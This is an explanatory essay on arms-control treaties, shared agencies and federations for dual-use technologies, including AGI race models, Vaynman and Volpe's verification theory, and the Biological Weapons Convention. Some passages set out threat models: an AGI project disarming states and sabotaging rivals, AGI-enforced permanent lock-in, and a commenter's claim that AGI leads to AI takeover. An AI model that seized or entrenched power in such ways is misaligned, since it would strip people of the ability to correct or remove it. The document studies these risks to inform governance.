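# Treaties, shared agencies and federations for controlling powerful dual-use technologies

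## The problem such agreements try to solve

Governments have tried for generations to agree on limits to technologies that benefit them in peace but threaten them in war. A technology is *dual-use* when it has both civilian and military uses. European Union export law uses the same definition, and its official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, lists software as well as physical goods. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for use in a bomb. Vaccine researchers need strains of dangerous viruses that an attacker could turn into a weapon; Luxembourg's guidance for exporters, Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, gives naturally occurring Ebola as an example. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them, but it also helps an intruder break in.

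Banning a dual-use technology entirely would prevent civilian uses such as generating electricity or making vaccines, but banning only its military use would leave everyone with the equipment and skill to break the ban. The difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology has spread through armies and industry.

### Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

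In a simple model, two states can each build something that could decide a conflict between them. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain its programme or race. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with the first state's listed first.

| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

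If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back alone. Racing gives the better result in both cases, so both states race, even if neither government is aggressive or stupid, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that only the order of the four payoffs matters. Each side must prefer cheating alone to joint restraint, joint restraint to a joint race, and a joint race to restraining itself alone. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military.

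An agreement can help by changing the payoffs. Suppose the threat of penalties cuts the value of racing alone from 5 to 2. A state now does better to restrain itself if it trusts its rival to do the same (3 against 2), but it still does better to race if it expects its rival to race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit apart.

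In a stag hunt, whether a state holds back depends on the probability *q* it assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraining is worth 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so restraint is the better choice only when *q* is above one half. If the payoff for holding back alone drops from 0 to, say, −5, because the loser might forfeit its independence, *q* must be above six sevenths.

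A state that cannot see its rival's work has no good grounds for confidence about it, so it plans for the worst, and its preparations then alarm the rival. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was about to fall behind. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes the dilemma harder to escape.

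Restraint can be easier when states deal with each other repeatedly, because a state can punish cheating later, but only if the first breach does not decide who wins.

### The case of AI

By late 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Rendall and colleagues think this coding work may be an early stage of a loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. People worry about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do essentially all economically useful mental work, and of superintelligence, far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform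 people at nearly all tasks by 2047; many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Private companies do most of the work at the frontier, but treaties bind states, so a government that promises restraint has to be able to impose it on firms it does not own.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race has the payoffs in the table above. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model in which two countries each choose a normal or a hurried path, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*. If one country hurries while the other does not, the slower one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Hurrying by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, standing for misuse, war or loss of control over the AI. The race is a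 prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt (their term is "coordination game") when *c* is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival does not. Say first place is worth 10, second place 2, and the slower country has one chance in four. Hurrying alone then lifts a country's odds from one half to three quarters, which is worth 2. If the shared danger costs less than 2, each country hurries whatever the other does. If it costs more, joint restraint can hold.

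In both versions, a country still wants to hurry once it believes its rival is hurrying. If either side speeds up, everyone is in danger, so a country that holds back alone bears the same risk with worse odds of winning.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before building superintelligence alone is worse than nobody building it. The essay assigns a value of 0 to a world where nobody builds it. A lone builder wins a prize *W* if it keeps control, and everyone suffers a loss *D* if it doesn't. Building alone is then the worse choice once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essay concludes that a pact among people who believe the risk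 is that high needs assurance more than enforcement.

The usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, a race also invites war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, and that the real obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race and similarly finds that accounting for cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

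The algebra in these models is sound, but the inputs are guesses, and a leader's guesses may differ from a philosopher's. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that a ruler who hopes AI will save him from ageing may value winning very highly. The dilemma also survives if only one of the two states has a prisoner's-dilemma ranking, so long as the other knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this variant, in which the second player would match restraint with restraint but can see that the first will not show any. A government that takes catastrophe seriously may therefore race because it thinks its rival does not take it seriously. It seems wise to design agreements for this harder game, even though the real one may prove easier.

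A state can also believe that a rival is racing when it isn't. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is neither talking nor behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither side yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Suspicious planners discount public behaviour as evidence, which is a reason to want inspection.

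Losing a race is so frightening because it could lead to *lock-in*, in which some value, ruler or institution becomes so entrenched that later people can hardly change it. Lock-in can occur even when change remains possible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes among its central cases rulers who could change course but never do. A race could end in lock-in because the first state to master a decisive technology might be able to overrule all the others. AI systems loyal to that state could then help it keep that power.

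### Limiting, owning and governing

States that want to avoid this can choose from three broad designs. All three start from a treaty, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states under international law. The designs differ in what the treaty sets up.

The simplest such agreement is a treaty in which each state keeps its own programme but promises to hold it below some limit. For uranium, every country would continue to run its own enrichment plants, and inspectors would measure their output.

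A *shared agency* is a body that several states set up by treaty to own or run a technology together. With nuclear technology, for example, the agency would own the enrichment plants, and no member would have its own. The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans, American proposals for atomic energy after 1945, proposed arrangements of this kind. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Under this scheme, the United States would run the AGI project from day to day, and other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

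A *federation* is a union in which states keep their own governments but give a common authority binding power over listed matters. If enrichment were on the list, the authority could make new rules about it as the technology changed, without needing each member to agree to a new treaty.

Each design leaves a different part of the race in place. Under a limiting treaty, two programmes continue and either side can cheat. A shared agency can merge the programmes, but its members then compete to control it. A federation has the most power to enforce its rules, but it requires states to give up the most power before they know how the others will use it.

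### How a treaty comes into force

Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless they choose another rule. Governments then sign it, but this usually doesn't complete the process. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature does not yet bind the state where a treaty calls for ratification. It signals willingness to continue, and it obliges the state in the meantime to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

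*Ratification* is the act by which a state gives the other parties its consent to be bound. Between signing and ratifying a treaty, a government can seek approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. For an AI treaty, those would include laws that bind AI companies.

A treaty enters into force on the terms written into it, often after a fixed number of ratifications. If the text has no such terms, every state that negotiated it must consent first, so a single reluctant government can delay it for the rest. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not come into force until January 1980. It needed 35 ratifications, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. A similar delay today would run past the dates that many current forecasts give for AGI. To act sooner, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally during ratification,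 but unless they agree otherwise, any state can stop doing so by giving notice that it will not join.

Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and under the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, none of them may use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A state that never consented is bound only by those of the treaty's rules that have separately become international custom, so a rival can stay out and keep developing the technology.

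No court can compel a state to answer for a breach unless that state has accepted the court's authority. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states, but it cannot take up a case on its own initiative, according to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance*. Every state in the case must consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains. By November 2021, 73 of the 193 members of the United Nations had consented in advance to a broad class of disputes, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *International Court of Justice*.

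No international police force exists to enforce these agreements. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such action. Enforcement among the leading AI powers therefore depends on what the parties can see of each other's conduct and what they are willing to do about it.

### The order of the choices

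Anyone designing or judging such an agreement has to ask first which outcomes could become permanent, because that determines how much sovereignty is worth giving up to avoid them. The next question is whether a treaty can limit the technology at all and, if not, whether a shared agency or a federation would do better. The parties then have to settle who gives up what first, since whoever moves first is exposed for a while. After that, they have to agree on where the limit lies and how inspectors will check compliance.

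Inspection requires decisions about what to publish and what to keep secret. Joint bodies need rules for dividing votes, control and benefits. The drafters must then prepare for violations and write the clauses on duration, amendment and exit. Getting rival states to agree comes last in this order, but negotiators will consider it from the first day and may have to revisit any of the earlier choices if a rival refuses.

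## Working out which outcomes could become permanent

If the worst outcome of a race would last ten years, a loose treaty that sometimes fails may be good enough. An outcome that would last for centuries justifies stronger measures, though those can also be hard to undo.

Many choices are hard to undo but not permanent. In 1846 the British Parliament passed a law to settle a dispute between railway companies over gauge, the distance between the rails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually leads to catastrophe, uses that law to illustrate how technologies become entrenched. People coordinate around an early choice and invest in it, and technical merit often matters less. A country can still change its gauge by paying for new track. The worry about AI is that somebody could defend an outcome so well that later generations could not change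 it, however much they spent.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locking in at some moment if its long-run form was uncertain before then and only a few possibilities remain likely afterwards. On this definition lock-in comes in degrees, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear.

### Three routes to a permanent outcome

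One state could win the race and stop every other state from catching up. The long-run future would then depend on the aims of whoever happened to be ahead.

The race could also go on for ever, if neither side will stop alone and neither can defeat the other. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists arms races among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, along with a rush to settle space that uses up its resources and evolutionary pressure towards ways of life that nobody would choose. William MacAskill describes another possibility in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence. If technology came to favour defenders strongly enough, conquest would stop, and whoever held the most territory and resources at that point could keep them indefinitely.

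An agency that states set up to control advanced AI could itself become permanent. If it has the sole right to build advanced AI, it must be able to stop others from building it, and its leaders could use the same power to stay in office. If the agency is strong, there may be nobody left who can remove it. A weak treaty would leave more of the race to build advanced AI in place, so a designer who guards against only one of these dangers will probably make another worse.

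### How AI could hold an institution's goals in place

Many rulers have tried and failed to control the future, because they die, cannot choose exactly what their successors will value, and leave behind institutions that change over time. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove these limits, allowing an institution to pursue almost any goals for millions of years. MacAskill restates the argument using an imaginary world power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever.

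The power first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then either has the AGI run the country directly or has every military and police robot obey the constitution, consult the AGI when in doubt, and watch for anyone building robots that would not obey it. A coup usually needs some soldiers to change sides, but these robots would not do so.

Next, the power stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Copies also protect against slow corruption. Suppose the power keeps three copies of a binary digit, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between inspections. If inspectors restore the value that at least two copies share, an error survives only when two or more copies flip between the same two inspections, which has a probability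 of about three in a million. More copies or more frequent inspections reduce that probability further.

An AGI that keeps learning might still drift from its original goals, so the power periodically reloads the stored original and has it examine the working versions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

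This arrangement has no succession problem, because the AGI does not age. A human ruler might also avoid one. MacAskill imagines that Stalin in the 1950s could train close imitations of himself and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with them. A regime that could design the values of new people and new AIs would hardly need to watch its subjects, since they would sincerely support it.

Several things could still break such an institution. The argument assumes that the institution's builders can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which current methods cannot do reliably. Error correction would not help, because it would preserve any mistakes in the original goals too. An unforeseen invention could upset the balance of power, at least until people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Outsiders could attack the institution. Its rulers might also reflect and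 change their minds, although a dictator who never hears an opposing argument has little reason to.

The rulers would not need all this machinery at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can probably hold power for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure the next forty. To last for ever, it has to keep getting better at holding power. If its risk of falling halves each period (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), it has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10%, its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, but it still has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years because each is twice as long as the last.

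MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-run future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. His essay gives reasons to expect a large reduction but doesn't include a calculation for the one-third figure.

Some of the responses come from sympathetic readers. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who now works for Forethought, reports in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that the series containing MacAskill's essay "pretty dramatically" changed his view of what was most worth doing. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He wrote that post before *AGI and Lock-in*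 appeared.

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that full global standardisation is unlikely because countries regulate technology differently and will probably continue to. This is a good reason to doubt that countries will gradually agree on a single permanent order, but it matters less if one state could impose its own.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such a power could arise without anyone planning it. In its scenario, a company, country or coalition builds the first AGI and can control it. Somebody has to decide what goals and rules to give the AGI, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control that AGI and the systems that follow it.

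If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon have superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the entire economy, build its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. Its board would in effect govern the world, even if the members had joined to supervise a research programme. They could choose to give power back, for instance by releasing the model to everyone, but nobody could force them to.

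The argument holds only if progress is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside the project. Fast progress gives rivals little time to respond, and sustained progress carries the leader further ahead. Progress must happen mostly inside the project because outsiders can stop a project that depends on them. For example, a country that makes essential chip-making equipment could refuse to supply it.

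Who runs the project also matters. A government can watch a company on its territory and seize it if necessary, so Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world. Other countries could threaten war over a national project or withhold equipment from it until they receive a copy of the model. A coalition is harder to stop, because it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

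The most cooperative arrangement is also the hardest for outsiders to check, which is a problem for anyone who favours a shared agency on grounds of safety. Forethought still prefers a coalition because it is less likely to become a dictatorship, and supports this with a very simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* countries would have to conspire to do it, the probability that all their leaders are willing is 0.2*ⁿ*, or 20% for one country, 4% for two and 0.16% for four.

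The model treats the leaders as independent of each other, but they would not be. A war or a depression could push many countries towards authoritarian rule at the same time. If there is a 3% chance of an event that turns all of them authoritarian, the risk is at least 3% however many countries join. *n* counts only the countries whose cooperation the plotters need. If one member holds enough votes to decide alone, *n* is one, and the other members add no protection.

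In a note it describes as work in progress, Forethought tentatively suggests several further design features that become more attractive if a world government is a real possibility, though other considerations could outweigh them. It suggests that a government should lead the project, because nobody has tested a company's board as a check on political power. It also suggests that the members should be democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote and partly because of public opinion. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

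Members would have fixed, weighted votes under a temporary charter. They would have to renegotiate it after some years, when AI could help them think the problem through. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Without these, a country that expects others to rule it might steal the model, rush its own programme and neglect safety, or attack the project.

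The assurances look like the weakest part of the scheme. A project that could disarm every other state could also break its promises to them, and those states would know this. They would want to keep something valuable under their own control, such as a necessary part of the chip supply chain.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note, which includes the Forethought model of autocracy, thought the question of who owns AGI missed the point. The commenter believed that AGI leads to AI takeover no matter who builds it. They argued that human masters would be a few steps from becoming more than human, and that an AI that permanently enforced human rule would be the real ruler.

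### If rivals stay close behind

The argument fails if progress is slow, because rivals would have years to copy the leader, and parliaments and courts would have time to act. Forethought accepts that AI progress could hit bottlenecks, that competitors could soon catch up and that existing governments could cope.

The outcome is less clear if progress is fast and rivals are only months behind. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a single number could measure AI capability. If that number doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. MacAskill expects growth to accelerate during an intelligence explosion, in which case a constant lead in time would become a growing lead in power.

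A 64-fold lead in research might give a much smaller advantage in a war, because new weapons have to be procured and produced, and the other side adapts. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), considered it highly implausible that the first state to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to reorder world politics.

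The American atomic monopoly supports the sceptics. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. In those four years the United States did not disarm the Soviet Union or prevent Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the blockade of West Berlin. It had only a handful of bombs at first, and using them would have meant starting another major war.

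A lead in AI could be easier or harder to keep than the atomic monopoly was. AI can help its owner build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb does not help its owner design a better one. But a stolen AI model would run immediately on suitable computers, while a state that stole a bomb design still needed years to produce the uranium or plutonium. Four years might also be long enough this time to make a lead permanent. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and at that pace a four-year monopoly would span forty years of progress.

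### A world with no outside

States could try to avoid the race by putting one body in charge. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code, if everyone followed it and favoured others who did.

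An agency that only ran uranium plants would fall well short of being a singleton, because its members would keep their armies and could defy it. An agency with the world's only superintelligence might well qualify, even if its treaty gave it narrow powers. *What is lock in* reports Riedel's view that if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in.

A good singleton could end arms races and share out the benefits of a new technology before any one state seized them. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. A bad one would be dangerous because it would have no competitors. When a state governs badly today, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to countries that do better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes emigration, because people harmed by a world government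 could not "vote with their feet".

Caplan finds the same weakness in the history of totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and their regimes were most secure when millions were starving. Change came under successors who were unwilling to keep accepting such suffering. Caplan attributes this largely to senior officials travelling abroad, seeing that freer countries were richer and happier, and losing faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by closing its borders, but then it would stop learning from other countries and fall behind.

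A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rival to fall behind. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would be nearly as stable. Caplan cites George Orwell's *1984*, in which three superstates at permanent war keep each other in power.

Caplan, writing before modern AI, thought that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lifespans might solve the succession problem. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would solve it more directly. AI could also ease the dilemma for a single country, because a regime would lose less by shutting out foreigners if AI did its research.

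Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that a single world state is at most 20% likely, because 25% of 20% is already the full 5%. Caplan admits that the estimates are guesses. They also don't show how much of the danger comes from unification itself, since a conquering dictatorship would produce both a single state and totalitarian rule. Caplan thinks any world government would begin democratically and might decay later.

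Bostrom objected to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. When Caplan summarised the chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader added that some form of world government was coming, so people should plan a democratic one with divided powers. Such a government would also deprive a would-be dictator of foreign enemies, the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another reader replied that governments already ignore written limits, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Immanuel Kant and, more recently, the political scientist Daniel Deudney looked for a solution in federations whose members remain states.

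### Comparing the risks

Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. The choice depends on how large each danger is. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship. An agency would cut this to 4% but has a 3% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship itself. The total risk falls from 10% to 7%, so the agency is worth having. If the race carried only a 2% risk and the agency halved it, the agency's own 3% risk would bring the total to 4%, and the world would be safer without the agency.

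Nobody knows the real figures. The risk from the race is especially uncertain for AI, because it depends on how fast and how concentrated progress turns out to be. The calculation is different for biological weapons, because a pathogen is unlikely to make its owner ruler of the world but could kill so many people that civilisation never recovered.

AI could also make an agreement permanent. MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and police AIs with a treaty, provided that each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. Neither would then need to fear that the other was about to cheat. But the treaty would also bind people born long after the signing, and a drafting error could become as hard to correct as the treaty was to break. To avoid this, the parties would have to ensure that only humans could amend the treaty and that the AIs enforcing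 it could not block amendments.

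## Testing whether the technology can be limited by treaty

A limiting treaty is less likely than a shared agency or a federation to create a permanent ruler, so it makes sense to ask first whether a treaty could control the technology. That depends partly on the technology. States have agreed to limit battleships and long-range missiles but not cyber weapons, although all three are related to civilian technologies.

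In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference between technologies to inspection. Each party to an agreement has to see enough of the other's activities to catch cheating, but a state that shows too much gives its rival secrets that could help in a war. Meeting both demands is much harder for some technologies than for others.

### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

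*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries, whereas a microbe looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether the civilian and military versions are made with the same equipment and methods. The third is deployment, since armed forces may keep a technology in different places from civilians or operate it differently. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If a state needs years to turn civilian equipment into weapons, others have time to notice.

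When distinguishability is low, spies and satellite photographs may not be enough, so inspectors may have to go inside buildings. How much this burdens the host country depends on *integration*, or how widely its armed forces and economy use the technology. Integration has two attributes, the range of uses and the marginal cost, which is the cost of making or using one more unit. Marginal cost matters because cheap technologies tend to spread.

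Under a treaty that limits armed drones, inspectors might visit a civilian factory to confirm that it was not making them secretly. They would also learn how many military drones of other kinds the country could produce in a war, where to bomb or sabotage the production line, and perhaps how to copy a valuable commercial power system. By contrast, inspectors at a uranium plant learn much less about the country's tanks and aircraft.

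Vaynman and Volpe grade military and civilian integration separately, because the two can differ. Armies, for example, use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches safely. Combining distinguishability and integration gives four situations.

| | Outsiders can easily tell military from civilian use | Outsiders cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: rivals need little inspection, and it would reveal little | Modest prospects: rivals need intrusive inspection, but can afford to allow it |
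| **Many uses** | Modest prospects: inspection would reveal a lot, but rivals can rely on their own intelligence or limit inspectors' access | Worst prospects: rivals need intrusive inspection and cannot afford to allow it |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The predictions assume that other things are equal. Two governments that badly want an agreement might still reach one in the dead zone, and two that don't want one can fail to agree wherever the technology falls.

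### The record of 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. This gave them 24 technologies. Five had changed so much that they divided each into two periods, which made 29 episodes. Counting the outcomes they list for each episode gives these totals:

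| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | 1 |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | 3 |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | 16 |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where outsiders could tell military from civilian use, but in only 4 of the 11 where they could not. The evidence that integration matters is much weaker. It made no difference in the first group, since states agreed every time. In the second group, states agreed in three of six episodes at one level of integration and one of five at the other, and a single different outcome would change this comparison a lot.

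Integration did affect how states checked compliance. In eight cases involving widespread but recognisable technologies, including the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, states relied only on their own intelligence gathering. In seven others they admitted inspectors but restricted where or when they could look. Under the Korean War armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

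The totals also make arms control look somewhat more successful than it has been. Victors imposed three of the sixteen agreements in the last row on defeated countries, and some of the others are narrow. For example, the agreement on lasers bans weapons designed to blind people but leaves nearly all other lasers unrestricted.

### Rockets and satellites

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. This was a serious obstacle when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

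By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger, and they still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites. The military had moved its missiles into hardened underground silos. American analysts could now easily tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979, which limited their long-range missiles.

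Vaynman and Volpe point out that an American intelligence estimate of 1971 attributed the change to visible differences between the rockets, which counts against better satellite cameras as the explanation. The balance of power is a harder objection to answer. In 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to refuse in 1964, whatever the inspections involved, but no longer had it by 1972.

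The Soviet military dug silos to protect its missiles from attack, which unintentionally made the missiles easier to recognise. A government that wanted a treaty could presumably separate its military and civilian programmes deliberately.

Satellites became harder to limit by treaty. In the 1960s a scientific satellite and an orbiting bomb looked different and did different jobs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't provide for verification, because American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough. Over the following decade spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors also came to use satellites, so inspecting one could reveal much more than before.

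The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without agreeing on one. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might help but could reveal too much.

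The satellite talks are better evidence for the theory than the rocket talks, because the same governments were reaching other agreements at the time. They signed SALT II in June 1979, during the period of the first anti-satellite talks, and in 1987 they accepted very intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles. Bad relations alone can't explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on satellites, though different interests might. From 1983 the Reagan administration was pursuing missile defences in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have hindered. Officials who did not want a treaty could have cited verification as a respectable reason to refuse one.

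### The ban on biological weapons

Only one of the five episodes in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a laboratory is breaking the ban therefore depends largely on the purpose of its work.

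The convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Within a few years of signing, the government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medical products and secretly worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

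In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they began to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped after a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

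From 1995, negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not reliably detect cheating and would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The theory predicts this combination of poor detection and exposed secrets in the dead zone.

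Governments did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when a conference of the parties set up a working group. Its mandate included "possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and has kept meeting since. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

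They may be further from success than the figure suggests. The group works by consensus, so one state can block the report, and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the group doesn't adopt the whole document. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says that states remain deeply divided over export controls, because some want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse it. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the group reports to a review conference in 2027.

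Even if delegates agreed to the whole draft, it would not provide for inspectors. It proposes another working group to discuss verification, and delegates spent part of August negotiating which topics that group could discuss. One compromise, recorded in a United Nations transcript, would let the group discuss agents and their quantities, equipment, and means of delivery.

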